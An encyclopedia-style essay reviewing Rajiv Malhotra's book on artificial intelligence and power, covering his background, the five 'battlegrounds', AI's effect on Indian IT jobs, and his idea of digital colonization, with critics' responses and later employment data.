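# Rajiv Malhotra on artificial intelligence, power and Indian sovereignty

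## Rajiv Malhotra and the plan of the book

Rajiv Malhotra is an Indian-American author and the founder of the Infinity Foundation, a non-profit in Princeton, New Jersey, that funds research on Indian civilization. Rupa Publications published his book *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Power: 5 Battlegrounds* in India around the start of 2021. The book is about who will own and direct artificial intelligence, and what will happen to countries that do neither. Malhotra expects economic, military and psychological power to become concentrated in a few American and Chinese hands, and warns that India could become a "digital colony" of one or both countries. His argument is hard to follow without several terms from his earlier books on India and the West.

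### Life and earlier books

Malhotra was born in New Delhi in 1950 and studied physics at St. Stephen's College, Delhi. He went to the United States in the early 1970s for a doctorate in physics but switched to computer science, at Syracuse University. He recalls in *AI & Its Social Impact* that AI was then "a very basic field" and that he needed a security clearance to go with his professor to meetings at the Pentagon. He became a corporate vice-president at the telecommunications company ITT. According to *Rajiv Malhotra A Brief Biography*, published on his own website, he then founded and ran technology companies in 20 countries and left business in the early 1990s. The publisher describes him as a "renowned physicist" on NetGalley's page for *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Power*, though the biography below that description mentions training in physics and no research career.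 He says he set AI aside for decades and returned to it about five years before the book.

The foundation has given more than 400 grants, some to major American universities. It has also published 14 volumes on the history of Indian science and technology, modeled on Joseph Needham's series about China. Malhotra's own books are more combative, and the AI book reuses two of their concepts.

One is Western universalism. Ajit Balakrishnan, who reviewed the AI book for the *Business Standard*, explains it as Western intellectuals' habit of using their own history as the reference point for all humanity (Balakrishnan (2021), in *The threats of 'Western Universalism'*). Malhotra's stock example is the comparison of Dalits, the castes at the bottom of the Indian hierarchy, with Black Americans; he objects that *jati*, the Indian system of birth groups, is not race. In the AI book he applies the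 same complaint to software. Malhotra told the Indian Society of Artificial Intelligence and Law that algorithms learn about Indian communities from the Western study of India, and so treat what is normal in the West as normal for everyone. Researchers could test this by comparing a system's answers about India with what Indians themselves report, but in the interview Malhotra bases his argument only on the source of the training material.

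The other concept is "Breaking India forces", from *Breaking India* (2011), which he wrote with Aravindan Neelakandan. Malhotra studied American financial disclosures, promotional material and conferences, and concluded that churches, think tanks, government bodies and academics were working together to build separatist identities among Dalits and in the Dravidian south. Such records can show who paid whom, but they are weaker evidence of intent. Malhotra writes only that he "began to wonder" about the gravest suspicion, that the campaigns served Western foreign policy. He is less tentative in the AI book, where he describes the foreign networks as "well-funded and AI savvy" and writes that their machine-learning systems already use Indian big data, the mass of records about people and places, to test ways of manipulating the public.

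Admirers describe Malhotra in military terms. The reviewer for the magazine *Manushi*, whose piece Malhotra's website reproduces, calls him "an intellectual kshatriya", after the warrior class of classical India. Critics place him on the Hindu right. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum described the quarrel that followed his 2002 essay against Wendy Doniger, an American scholar of Hinduism, as a "war" by "the Hindu right" on American academics. Other writers call him a Hindu nationalist or a public proponent of Hindutva, the political ideology that defines Indian nationhood through Hindu identity and culture. Malhotra himself has written that chauvinistic books about Hinduism are "a recipe for disaster", and at a 2021 conference he blamed India's neglect of AI partly on activists of the RSS, the main Hindu nationalist organization.

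In 2015 Richard Fox Young of Princeton Theological Seminary and Andrew Nicholson, the author of *Unifying Hinduism*, accused Malhotra of plagiarizing that book in *Indra's Net* (2014). Malhotra replied that he had cited Nicholson explicitly 30 times and had no ill intent. He removed most of those references from a revised edition in 2016.

### What counts as AI

Malhotra uses "AI" much more loosely than an engineer would. In his summary of the book, the term covers the "ecosystem of technologies that AI propels forward as their force multiplier": quantum computing, semiconductors, nanotechnology, medical technology, brain-machine interfaces, robotics, aerospace and 5G mobile networks. He adds biotechnology when he discusses the rivalry between the United States and China.

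This broad definition is useful in a book about power because a country can train excellent programmers and still depend on others for chips and network equipment, a dependence that a narrow definition would leave out. *Tech Leaders Discussion on Rajiv Malhotra's AI Book*, by Sejuti Banerjea, summarizes a panel discussion with Malhotra in which P. R. Kumar, an engineering professor at Texas A&M University, welcomed the inclusive definition. But Kumar soon had to distinguish between the technologies it covers. He said India can manage machine learning, face recognition and good databases, whereas a semiconductor plant costs $5 billion to begin with and is very hard for India to build. Because Malhotra's term covers all of these, his statement that India is at least a decade behind China in AI does not specify which of them are behind, or by how much.

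The book's central definition of AI is oddly narrow. David Teich, a Forbes columnist who reviewed the book on LinkedIn in January 2021, complained that the opening chapter equates AI with deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. He also rejected Malhotra's description of big data as a "foundational concept of AI", saying that it is just a lot of data and that developers train more focused systems on much less. He was willing to overlook the emphasis on deep learning, since that is the main way modern AI will affect the things Malhotra writes about. This concession was fair, because GPT-3, the language model that Malhotra discussed with the panel, is a deep-learning system, and so are the models that followed it. The complaint about data is more serious, because Malhotra treats India's data as national wealth. If small, well-chosen datasets are enough for many purposes,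 a large national stock of records is worth less for those purposes than Malhotra supposes.

### Five battlegrounds and one model

Malhotra uses "battleground" to mean an area of life in which AI upsets an existing balance of power, and the book names five. The chapter numbers below come from *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Power*, a review in the journal *Current Science* by Y. Narahari, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Science.

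1. Economic development and jobs (chapter 2), where Malhotra expects machines to make a large share of present work obsolete.
2. Power in the world order (chapter 3), chiefly the contest between China and the United States.
3. Psychological control of desires and agency (chapter 4), where users hand their choices to platforms that profit from steering them.
4. The metaphysics of the self and its ethics (chapter 5), a dispute between the view that a person is a biological machine and traditions that put consciousness first.
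5. India's future (chapters 6 to 10), where the other four meet.

Chapters 1 to 5 form a part on "Algorithm versus Being", and the rest of the book, roughly a third of the main text, is about India. The five struggles Malhotra describes differ in kind. India is a place where the other four happen, and he concedes that psychological control is an unusual sort of battle, since the companies understand the game and most of their customers do not know they are in it.

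Malhotra connects the areas on this list with a model of change. Rival parties already face each other in each area, and before AI their strengths roughly balance. AI then strengthens some of them far more than others, which breaks the equilibrium and brings them into open conflict. Malhotra calls the resulting period of chaos "inevitable". Eventually a new equilibrium forms, and with it "a new kind of world". At the panel he said this was perhaps 25 to 50 years away, with unrest in between that could turn violent. He expects chaos rather than gradual adjustment because the change is so fast. During the industrial revolution capital was scarce and news travelled slowly, so the move from farm to factory took generations, while AI reaches people in the middle of their careers.

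The new equilibrium may not be a good one. In a passage that the *Manushi* reviewer quotes, Malhotra predicts that elites will at some point argue for "depopulating the earth".

The model organizes a very wide subject well enough, but it is much weaker as a forecast. Malhotra's summary gives no way to measure how far a balance has tipped or to tell the period of chaos from ordinary economic and political change, so almost any event of the next few decades would fit. Speed alone also does not make chaos inevitable, because governments can cushion a fast change and rivals can copy a new technology before its first owners have locked in their lead. Malhotra must believe something similar, because he wrote the book to stir Indian policymakers into action. Narahari reads him as saying that China and the United States are competing to shape the new equilibrium, and that India must invest heavily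 to have any part in this.

### General intelligence and the question of control

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that can match people across the whole range of intellectual tasks, plays only a small part in this scheme. When the Indian Society of Artificial Intelligence and Law raised it, Malhotra said that AGI is "not as far away as many people might think" and that there is no real break between AGI and other AI. He compared progress to climbing stairs. On this view, there is no threshold at which a government should begin to worry, so it would be a mistake to wait for AGI before making policy.

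Arun Teja Polcumpally, then a doctoral student at O. P. Jindal University, reviewed the book in *Book Review*. He described Malhotra as convinced that AI would shape the coming decade, and advised readers to take this to mean that AI would spread into every part of life at a fairly shallow level, not that general intelligence would arrive within ten years.

Malhotra worried more about practical near-term systems than about AGI. He told the Society that AGI research was still academic and largely open, while near-term systems "are now becoming closed". His example at the panel was GPT-3, which OpenAI had first let people use free of charge and then licensed exclusively to Microsoft, so that Indians would have to pay. M. Vidyasagar, a former director of the Indian defence ministry's centre for AI and robotics, disagreed, saying that AI tools are open source and would remain available to Indian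 developers. Shailesh Kumar, the chief data scientist at the telecom company Reliance Jio, called open source a façade, because companies give away only what rivals cannot turn against them. Google released TensorFlow, its software for building machine-learning systems, but kept the data that makes it powerful. Malhotra and Vidyasagar were partly talking about different things. Vidyasagar was right about the programming tools, which anyone could download, but GPT-3 was a finished system whose owner could set the terms of use.

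The book is mainly about the terms of access to AI. In a published excerpt, Malhotra writes that private companies, some of which will soon be stronger than many states, will decide who gets this new form of power. He says very little about AI escaping everyone's control, and none of his five battlegrounds sets people against machines with aims of their own. He does write that agency is passing from humans to machines, but the machines he describes serve their owners. In the last of his five stages of emotional manipulation, for example, users behave as the machine's developers want them to.

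Malhotra comes closest to discussing machines that act against their owners when he talks about accountability. He told the Society that a learning algorithm keeps changing as new data arrives, so its makers cannot say exactly how it reached a decision, and an explanation that is correct today may be wrong tomorrow. His conclusion is about legal liability. Polcumpally notes that Malhotra grants machines intelligence but denies them consciousness and selfhood, which may be why a machine acting against its owner hardly figures in his scheme. That is not a good reason to leave the possibility out, because software can do things its operators never intended without having a self.

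Some sympathetic readers use stronger language but ask much the same question. A former Deputy Chief of India's Integrated Defence Staff, reviewing the book for the *Daily Guardian*, wrote that machines would surpass human competence, but his military worry was that robot soldiers might obey their makers instead of the army using them. Subhodeep Mukhopadhyay, in *Artificial Intelligence*, calls mental dependence on algorithms "the biggest existential threat". AI safety researchers usually reserve "existential" for human extinction or a permanent loss of control over the future.

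### The 2023 essays and the book's reception

Malhotra promised a sequel with concrete ideas for putting India ten to twenty years ahead. His biography, which lists titles up to 2024, does not include it. In 2023 he published *The Power of Future Machines*, a 280-page collection that he edited with Manogna Sastry, who holds a master's degree from the Indian Institute of Astrophysics, and T. N. Sudarshan, a computer scientist who works on AI. In a review of the same name in Organiser, a weekly close to the RSS, Sudarshan speaks of about 100 authors, but the book's table of contents has nine chapters and names eight authors besides Malhotra.

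The opening chapter is a set of conversations with Malhotra about the battlegrounds, and much of the rest adds detail on global power. Velina Tchakarova is more hopeful than Malhotra because she thinks India's population, engineers and official support could make it a major player. Ruchir Sharma gives historical background to the idea of digital colonization, tracing AI to the European Enlightenment, which he regards as a project of both empire and reason. Lt. Gen. P. J. S. Pannu writes on national security, and another chapter records a discussion with the Indian Army Training Command. Ishwara Bhat A. examines bias in content moderation, while Mukhopadhyay and Divya Reddy see AI as enabling Western universalism. Other chapters cover physics and Vedic wisdom. No chapter is devoted to jobs. Organiser's reviewer mentions the risk of AI "beyond human control" among the themes, though no chapter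 title refers to it.

The AI book had a warm reception, though much of it came from sympathetic outlets or from Malhotra himself. His list of *Reviews & Media Coverage* has 22 entries, nearly all from the first half of 2021, including an excerpt, an interview, several of his own articles and a piece in the right-wing magazine *Swarajya*. Outside that circle, Balakrishnan thought Malhotra's point of view "worth a careful read", and Narahari wrote that the book's questions may look hyperbolic but rest on logical arguments. The sharper criticism came from Teich, who found the chapter on the self the weakest and "too metaphysical", and from Polcumpally, who called the treatment of job losses biased. On her blog, Anuradha Goyal (*Artificial Intelligence and Future of Power by Rajiv Malhotra*) complained that the book was repetitive and could have been half as long.

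## Jobs, outsourcing and people left without work

Malhotra's first battleground is work. He accepts that AI will create jobs but argues that most of the people it puts out of work will not get them. He worries most about India, because its best-known modern industry sells the labour of programmers and call-centre staff to foreign clients, and because hundreds of millions of Indians have too little schooling to move into technical work.

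### Who gets the new jobs

In *The 5 Battlegrounds*, a collection of passages from the book on his website, Malhotra says he thinks AI differs from earlier machines because it spreads faster and takes over judgment, intuition and creativity, which those machines left to people. He admits that any answer to whether some human abilities will stay out of its reach is "speculative at best". He also fairly recounts the history that economists who are relaxed about automation usually cite. Machines shrink an old trade, the surplus workers move into new ones, and cheaper goods raise living standards. The Luddites, weavers who destroyed power looms in nineteenth-century Britain, correctly saw the threat to their own wages but did not foresee these long-run gains.

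Malhotra's argument about India would hold even if AI created as many jobs as it destroyed. The new jobs require an education that few young Indians receive, and Western multinationals quickly hire those who do. The jobs cluster in places such as Silicon Valley and Bengaluru and go to the young, while workers displaced in middle age become obsolete. Companies promise retraining, but he sees no credible commitment to pay for it and suspects some of the talk is public relations. He expects an "unemployable class" to form while employers still complain of a shortage of specialists.

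He also rejects the obvious remedy of redistributing money from rich to poor through taxation, calling it "at best, idealistic" because the rich would have to overcome their greed. But taxes are compulsory, and elsewhere in the book he complains that India already spends heavily on the basic needs of hundreds of millions of people. It is fair to ask whether the country could afford to support many more, but he doesn't answer that by pointing to greed.

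Malhotra blames some of the complacency on the reports that policymakers read. In *Why India Should Increase its AI Budget to Deter USA*, he writes that most of them start from a Western framework and add Indian statistics. He says they focus on large companies, use leading questions with executives and employees, seldom estimate what AI would cost to install and run, and treat the poorest 500 million Indians as an afterthought. According to Banerjea's summary of the 2021 panel, he named the government think tank NITI Aayog and consultancies such as McKinsey, and said that 90% of Indian workers are self-employed or work in small and medium-sized businesses.

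This is a reasonable criticism of the reports, but a gap in the research does not show that the poor will lose their work. A World Bank summary puts 7% of South Asian jobs in the category most at risk, those highly exposed to AI with little to gain from working alongside it, compared with 15% in other emerging markets. South Asia's exposure is low because so much of its work is manual or agricultural. But such estimates measure whether AI can do a person's tasks, so they miss Malhotra's example of the street vendor who loses customers to Amazon.

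Shailesh Kumar of Reliance Jio gave the panel two counterexamples. The ride-hailing platform Ola connects drivers with passengers and, in his view, does not disrupt jobs. Jio keeps the *kirana*, or neighbourhood grocery, in the supply chain and gives it digital tools for managing stock and prices. A company can evidently build a platform around small traders instead of driving them out. But Kumar worked for one of the companies he praised, and Banerjea records no figures for what the drivers or shopkeepers earn. Both examples also involve connecting buyers with sellers, which does not help a clerk whose whole task a machine can now do. Kumar saw no future in the data labelling that some IT workers do for AI systems.

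Almost everyone wants machines to take over sewer cleaning, a job at the bottom of the labour market. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues, 2026) cites government data on 498 deaths among workers cleaning sewers and septic tanks between January 2019 and June 2026. Chennai's water board now uses robots that clean manholes from above, and former cleaners could operate them, but there is no verified public count of how many have retrained. Malhotra's question about who pays for the transition matters even where automation is plainly good.

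### Labour arbitrage and the building site

In *Exporting manpower and importing technology*, an excerpt from the book, Malhotra asks the reader to imagine a contractor who brings poor villagers from Bihar to a building site in Delhi. The labourers send money home, perhaps buy a scooter, and become the heroes of their village. But when the job ends, the client has the building, the contractor has made a quick profit, and the labourers own "not so much as a single brick" and must look for another job.

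India's software industry, he argues, works in the same way. It lives on labour arbitrage, which means hiring workers where wages are low and selling their work where wages are high. Indian firms paid programmers Indian salaries, marked up the rate, and still charged American clients less than American staff would have cost. Malhotra gives three reasons why this defeats itself in the long run:

1. Indian wages must stay well below those in the client's country, which drives the best people abroad.
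2. Other poor countries can enter the business and undercut India.
3. Client countries tighten their immigration laws to protect their own workers, which leaves Indian exports at the mercy of foreign politics.

None of these reasons involves AI, and they show only that the business is vulnerable, since Indian wages can rise a long way before the gap closes. The third has some recent support. Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026) attributes part of a surge in subcontracting costs to tougher American visa policies.

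The analogy fits ownership better than income. A salary without equity can still lift a family out of poverty, and programmers take their skills to the next job. Malhotra grants that arbitrage brought quick employment and helped train the workforce, but he complains that planners mistook it for a lasting strategy.

AI adds a fourth reason, and probably a stronger one. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an hour of routine programming costs an American client $60 at home. An Indian firm spends $20 on the same hour, including $12 for the programmer's wage, and charges $25. The client saves $35 and the firm keeps $5. Then an AI system becomes available that can do the same work for $4. If nobody needs to check the result, the client buys it directly. The Indian firm cannot match that price even with no profit and no overheads, because the wage alone is three times as high.

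The Indian firm keeps some of the business if a person must spend six minutes checking the AI's result. An American checker would cost the client $6, bringing the total, including the AI, to $10. The Indian firm can do the checking for $2, so it can charge $7.50 for the whole task and win the work.

| Illustrative figures for one task | Before AI | AI with Indian checking |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of AI | $0 | $4 |
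| Cost of Indian labour and overheads | $20 | $2 |
| Price to the client | $25 | $7.50 |
| Firm's profit | $5 | $1.50 |
| Profit as a share of the price | 20% | 20% |
| Human working time | 60 minutes | 6 minutes |

The firm's percentage margin is unchanged, but it makes 70% less profit on each task and needs a tenth of the labour. It would have to sell more than three times as many tasks to restore its profit, and ten times as many to keep all its staff. The firm's owners could therefore fare much better than its workers.

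Actual prices for call centres support the same conclusion. Using figures from industry pricing guides, Ravindran and colleagues put an Indian agent at 8 to 20 rupees a minute and a professionally managed AI voice service at 4 to 9 rupees. They describe the gap as four- or fivefold, but those ranges suggest it is closer to twofold. They also cite a forecast by the research firm Gartner that by 2030 AI will cost more than $3 for each customer problem it resolves. That would exceed the cost of many offshore agents, so the Indian agent could become the cheaper option again.

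### The comparison with the Industrial Revolution

Malhotra argues that the Industrial Revolution happened slowly enough in the West to spare people in mid-career, but he fears that India will suffer a repeat of the disaster it caused there. He told the panel that it moved jobs from India to Britain and led to India's impoverishment and colonization. He expects AI to produce a similarly unequal result much faster, and cites a forecast by the consultancy Bain that automation will displace workers two to three times as fast as the earlier shifts out of farming and manufacturing. People in mid-career will be "too young to retire but too old to retrain easily". With a new equilibrium 25 to 50 years away, many of them would not work again under better conditions.

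Malhotra overstates the contrast. By his own account, the Luddites immediately lost work and wages, so machines were already ruining people in mid-career two centuries ago. He also supports his claim about speed by noting that the telephone took 75 years to reach 50 million users and the mobile phone 12, but the spread of consumer products is weak evidence of how quickly employers reorganize work. His point about retraining still holds, because a 45-year-old programmer gains little from jobs that appear a generation later.

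In *AI and Jobs*, a study from the Delhi research institute ICRIER with support from OpenAI, Mishra, Kedia and colleagues (2026) argue that "this time is no different". They say firms first produce the same output with fewer people, but lower costs then reduce prices, demand grows, and firms eventually hire again. They acknowledge that this depends on competition, since a monopolist could keep the savings as profit. This condition matters because Malhotra expects a handful of companies to dominate AI.

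### Surplus people and depopulation

Malhotra takes the idea of an unemployable class to an extreme. He expects AI to make a life without work seem normal, even desirable. Someone will have to feed and entertain the unemployed, who will grow passive while a small, technologically enhanced elite takes charge. He calls this "the crash of civilization" and predicts that elites will argue for depopulation at this stage. In passages that a sympathetic reviewer quotes, the elites come to see the masses as a "parasitic liability", and the population then falls over several decades. Malhotra means this as a warning. The book's promotional text raises only the question of whether depopulation will become unavoidable.

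Malhotra gives very little evidence for this prediction. The closest *The 5 Battlegrounds* comes is a reference to thinkers who would separate social status from work and guarantee everyone's basic needs. They want to support the unemployed, which is very different from wanting fewer of them. Regarding people as a burden also doesn't automatically lead to getting rid of them, and Malhotra himself calls India's large population an "albatross".

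Malhotra does not show why an elite would prefer a smaller population to paying for the present one, when highly productive machines should make that support cheaper. Nor does he explain how the elite could impose its preference on governments and voters. His prediction is also hard to reconcile with his own account of digital platforms, in which companies grow rich on the attention and data of the same masses he expects the elite to discard. He could reply that users without an income are worth little to advertisers, but he would then need to explain who buys what the machines produce.

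### Indian IT jobs in 2025 and 2026

The forecast about outsourcing is easier to test. Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), India's largest IT services company, had 580,000 employees in early 2026, more than 20,000 below its 2022 peak, according to *Code red for India's coders*, a New York Times report reprinted in The Star. That number rose to 598,056 by September 2026, after three quarterly increases, according to *TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers* (Dhruvaraj, 2026). Infosys had 332,542 employees at the same date, only 551 more than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Infosys Adds 4,480 Employees as IT Services Attrition Falls to 12.7%* (2026). The five largest firms added 16,055 people in six months, compared with 3,097 in the same period of 2025, when TCS was laying off nearly 20,000.

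The industry employs more than six million people and earns nearly $300 billion a year, but growth is slow. In the September quarter, revenue rose by 2.3% at HCLTech, 1.2% at Infosys and 0.5% at TCS, and was flat at Wipro, according to EconoTimes' *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth* (2026). Dhruvaraj (2026) reports in *India's IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures* that operating margins held at 24% for TCS and 21% for Infosys. So labour arbitrage has not collapsed, but percentage margins can stay steady even when there is much less work for people.

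Graduates have felt the slowdown. TCS made 25,000 offers to new graduates for the current financial year, and any more would depend on demand, Malik (2026) reports in *TCS made 25,000 fresher offers for FY27; future hiring depends on demand*. In 2022 it hired 100,000 new workers, though the figures may not cover the same kinds of recruit. At one engineering college near Delhi, the share of graduates who had a job when they left fell from 85% to 75%.

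Evidence on hiring complicates Malhotra's claim that the young will gain at the expense of the middle-aged. In Mishra and colleagues' survey of 651 IT establishments, 65% said that AI had reduced hiring. Over two years, 55% had cut entry-level employment and 35% had increased it, while more had increased mid-level employment than had cut it. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026), which is not specific to India, found that firms adopting AI coding tools shifted their demand from entry-level to experienced workers.

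Some evidence also supports Malhotra. The head of the staffing company TeamLease Digital told Business Standard that layoffs were outpacing replacement hiring, particularly among people with 5 to 12 years' experience in testing, maintenance and support. TCS took on about 24,000 graduates in six months while its total headcount rose by 13,537, so the rest of its workforce must have shrunk by roughly 10,000. Ordinary resignations could account for much of that. Whether people do routine work seems to predict who loses out better than their age does.

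AI is not the only possible cause. Hiring boomed during the pandemic and then slowed, and Business Standard's *India's IT companies likely to see sombre H1 FY27 as weakness persists* (2026) also blames economic uncertainty and geopolitical volatility. *The Most Exposed Sector Meets the Shock* (2026) tries to separate AI's effect from the others. Its author scored 13 listed Indian IT firms by how much of their work language models could do, then compared their hiring before and after 2022, allowing for lasting differences between firms and for shocks common to all.

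Annual net hiring fell from 8.3% to 3.1% at the more exposed firms and stayed near 7.7% at engineering firms with low exposure. But the main estimate was small and imprecise, a slowdown of about 0.4 percentage points for each standard deviation of exposure. Using only the better-quality data raised it to about 3.9 points and made it statistically significant. With so few firms, a slump in one line of business could produce a similar pattern. The data also end in fiscal 2025, before the TCS layoffs. The study provides some evidence that AI has slowed hiring, but none that it has caused mass unemployment.

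The evidence supports Malhotra better on geography and retraining. Bengaluru and Hyderabad have the most listings for AI jobs, followed by Pune and Chennai, according to Bizz Buzz's *AI boom, job gloom* (2025). Only 4% of the establishments in the ICRIER survey had given AI training to more than half their staff in the previous year, and 89% had trained a quarter or fewer. TCS reported 17.1 million hours of learning in three months, about 29 hours for each employee. But such programmes do little for people a company has already dismissed. Rohan Sharma, who runs an AI company, complains in ThePrint's *Western AI agents are coming for India's IT jobs* (2026) that the government still has no transition policy for these workers.

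Data on IT firms cannot show what will happen to street vendors, farm workers or the rest of the poorest 500 million, and they have no bearing on depopulation. Headcounts also don't settle the complaint about ownership, because an Indian contractor can prosper in the AI business while depending on technology that belongs to someone else. TCS's annualized revenue from AI services rose from $1.8 billion to $3.1 billion during 2026, but India's largest outsourcing firms have also signed deals to expand their use of products from Anthropic and OpenAI.

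## Digital colonization and India's independence

Malhotra believes that a country that rents its technology from foreigners will lose its independence. He uses "digital colonization" to mean rule over a country's economy, communication and opinion by the foreign owners of its data, software and platforms. Malhotra (2021), in *Digital Colonization*, an excerpt from the book, warns that India may be "already well on its way" to digital colonization.

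His case rests on five premises:

1. India's data is national wealth, because the country is unusually diverse in its genetics, culture and natural resources.
2. India gives this wealth away. Ministries keep their records in separate silos, and foreigners understand the value of the records better than Indian officials do.
3. Foreigners own the technology. Americans own most of the algorithms, databases and platforms, the hardware is mostly Chinese, and the owners have "no legal accountability in India".
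4. The owners' lead compounds, because the data they already hold keeps improving their systems. India stays about a generation behind.
5. Control of this kind turns into political and military rule.

The colonial comparison is older than the book. Mukesh Ambani, the chairman of Reliance Industries, called for a movement against "data colonisation" in January 2019, and the media scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias published a theory of "data colonialism" the same year. In an essay cited by the Carnegie Endowment (2024), the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane wrote about the "algorithmic colonization of Africa", where Western companies own most of the digital infrastructure.

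Malhotra argues that the British created Indology, the Western study of Indian civilization, to model how Indians behave and to govern them accordingly. He says American departments of South Asian studies took over this work after the Second World War, and he calls digital platforms "the latest evolution in this enterprise". But advertisers want sales rather than the obedience that colonial governors wanted, so this history of surveillance is better evidence of what someone could do with detailed profiles of Indians than of what Google intends.

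### Data as national wealth

A recipe from Jharkhand illustrates the first premise. The Ho people cook the flowers of the amaltas tree, which they call *hari ba*. An AI model asked for the recipe mistook it for *hari bhari subzi* and explained how to make a vegetable stir-fry, according to Shaastra's *AI for India* (2026). Karya, the Indian company that documented the recipe, collects speech in local languages because so little of this knowledge is online. Project Vaani, at the Indian Institute of Science, has asked people in 160 districts to describe pictures of local places in their own words.

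Foreign systems lack some data that India could supply, but someone has to collect it first. The Ho recipe, for example, was unusable by a machine until someone went to Jharkhand and recorded it. Ganesh Ramakrishnan, who directs the government-funded BharatGen project, told Shaastra that the Indian material needed for agriculture, law and government does not yet exist in adequate digital form. Much of the value therefore comes from collecting and organizing the data. Most of that value goes to people building products for Indians, since material like Ho recipes would do little to help a foreign laboratory improve its model's coding.

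Malhotra's main example of India giving data away is the Kumbh Mela, a Hindu pilgrimage festival that draws tens of millions of people. In an interview with the Indian Society of Artificial Intelligence and Law, he said that Yogi Adityanath, the chief minister of Uttar Pradesh, had let foreigners collect data there even though Malhotra had personally briefed him on the danger. Malhotra called this "a serious blunder" and said the state should have invited bids from five to ten Indian universities. The interview's editors date the episode to 2017, but The India Forum's *The ‘Spectacle’ of the ‘Mahakumbh’* (2025) places the festival of that period in 2019, so 2017 may be the year of the agreement or a mistake. Malhotra does not name the contractor or describe the terms, and his own account is the only evidence for the episode.

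His suspicion predates his interest in AI. In Organiser (2015), he objected to a Harvard project on "mapping" the Kumbh Mela, because British colonizers had also mapped India's people and religious practices to control them. He predicted that studies of women and caste at the festival would follow and would set pilgrims against one another. But the Harvard team published its findings as a book, which Indian officials could use as easily as anyone else.

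The main difficulty with treating data as treasure is that India still has its records after a foreign company copies them. Malhotra writes of a "drain" of data, the word Indian nationalists used for the wealth Britain took, but shipping silver out of Bengal left Bengal with less of it. India does lose exclusivity when its records are copied, and with it the power to charge for access or to keep the records from someone who would use them to manipulate voters. These losses are real, but Indians can still build something with the same data. Malhotra says that most of it is raw and unorganized, so a ban on exporting it would not make it more useful at home.

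### The East India Company

Malhotra calls the rise of the technology giants "the return of Britain's East India Company". The Company began in 1600 as a modest trading business and went on to collect taxes, run courts and command an army. By 1791 it counted as a sovereign power, according to The Week's *From East India Company to Big Tech* (2025). Malhotra concludes that a private firm can acquire the powers of a state while people still think of it as a business. In a passage that Balakrishnan quotes, Malhotra also writes that the Company built its empire "largely with the help of myopic and selfish" Indian leaders. He sees entrepreneurs who sell promising companies to foreign buyers as the successors of those leaders.

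The comparison is strongest where a private company acts as judge. Platforms decide whose posts spread and whose accounts to close, and Malhotra likens this to the Company settling disputes among the rajas. The comparison is much weaker on force and money. Malhotra concedes that technology companies will not wield military power, "at least not directly". In 1765 the Company won the right to collect Bengal's taxes, which paid for soldiers to conquer more land that it could also tax. No platform has a similar source of growth. Users can also leave, though Malhotra is right that those who have spent years building a following lose a lot by doing so.

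Lobbying is a more realistic route to political power. The Carnegie essay describes how hard it was to work on technology policy in Delhi without being drawn into Big Tech's influence. Joshua Ehrlich, a historian of the Company, is cautious about the analogy. He writes in *The East India Company and the Politics of Knowledge* that the Company "may not have been a lineal ancestor" of today's knowledge businesses, although it raised many of the same questions. In an interview with CASI, the University of Pennsylvania's India centre, he argued that companies need legitimacy and so must answer to outsiders to some extent. The Company's critics did better when they held it to its own promises than when they denied that it could ever keep them. Malhotra pays little attention to this kind of pressure.

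Allison Stanger's version of the analogy creates a different problem for him. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2025), she compares the Company's takeover of India with the rapid advance of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, into American public life. In her account, the United States is the society at risk. If American companies can colonize Americans, Indian ownership would not be enough to protect Indians.

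In an interview from around 2022, Malhotra said, "This colonization will start by 2030" (BeerBiceps' *A Cyber World War Is Coming*). He didn't explain how to tell when it had begun, and the book already describes India as slipping into colonial status. A reasonable test would be whether a foreign power can switch off a service that India needs and demand a concession for restoring it.

### Courts, open source and the 2026 shutdown

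Malhotra overstated the difficulty when he told the 2021 panel that nobody can effectively sue these companies in India because they keep escalating the case until it reaches an American court. India's competition regulator fined Google about 1,338 crore rupees (about $160 million) in 2022 over its Android phone software, and an Indian tribunal upheld the fine. India also banned TikTok in 2020. But an individual with a suspended account has far less leverage than a government, and Malhotra may have been thinking mostly of such cases, since he complains that platforms have often wronged him.

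Malhotra also uses a figure about Google to show how independent the companies have become. According to the passage that David Teich quotes in his review, reproduced on Malhotra's website, Google received more than 10,000 requests for private data from the US government in one year and "decided to comply 93 times". The 93 is almost certainly a percentage. American federal, state and local authorities made 12,271 requests in 2011, and Google complied at least partly with 93% of them, according to Nextgov's *Government Requests for Google User Data Rise* (2012). That is about 11,400 requests, more than a hundred times the number in the book.

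The correction supports the opposite conclusion. Teich asked what chance smaller nations had if Google ignored the United States, but Google cooperated with American authorities nearly every time. It also honoured 70% of India's requests in the first half of 2011. The figures do support another of Malhotra's worries, that American companies will put American interests first.

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds, and the company cut off access (Martin (2026), in *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*). According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 just over two weeks later, after working with the government to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests. In April, it had already limited an earlier model, Claude Mythos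 Preview, to selected organizations because of its hacking ability (Epoch AI (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*).

The panel's moderator had asked whether other countries might deny India AI as they had once denied it nuclear technology. Vidyasagar answered with his point about open-source tools, but Malhotra and Shailesh Kumar thought such tools were of little use without the owners' data and scale. According to Banerjea, Malhotra expected "technology imperialism" rather than denial, with foreign owners selling access and keeping control. Kumar pointed out that India imported every layer of the technology, from chips and computers to software, data and AI, so a supplier at any level could cut it off. The June order matched Kumar's warning more closely than Malhotra's, since the US government withdrew the product altogether.

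But later events have also supported Vidyasagar's answer, which now applies to more than programming tools. Since 2021, Chinese companies have released open-weight models that are only some months behind the best American ones. These are complete systems whose trained parameters anyone can download. An Indian company running one on its own machines would have noticed no change in June. Kumar was wrong to think that companies would release only what was of little use to competitors.

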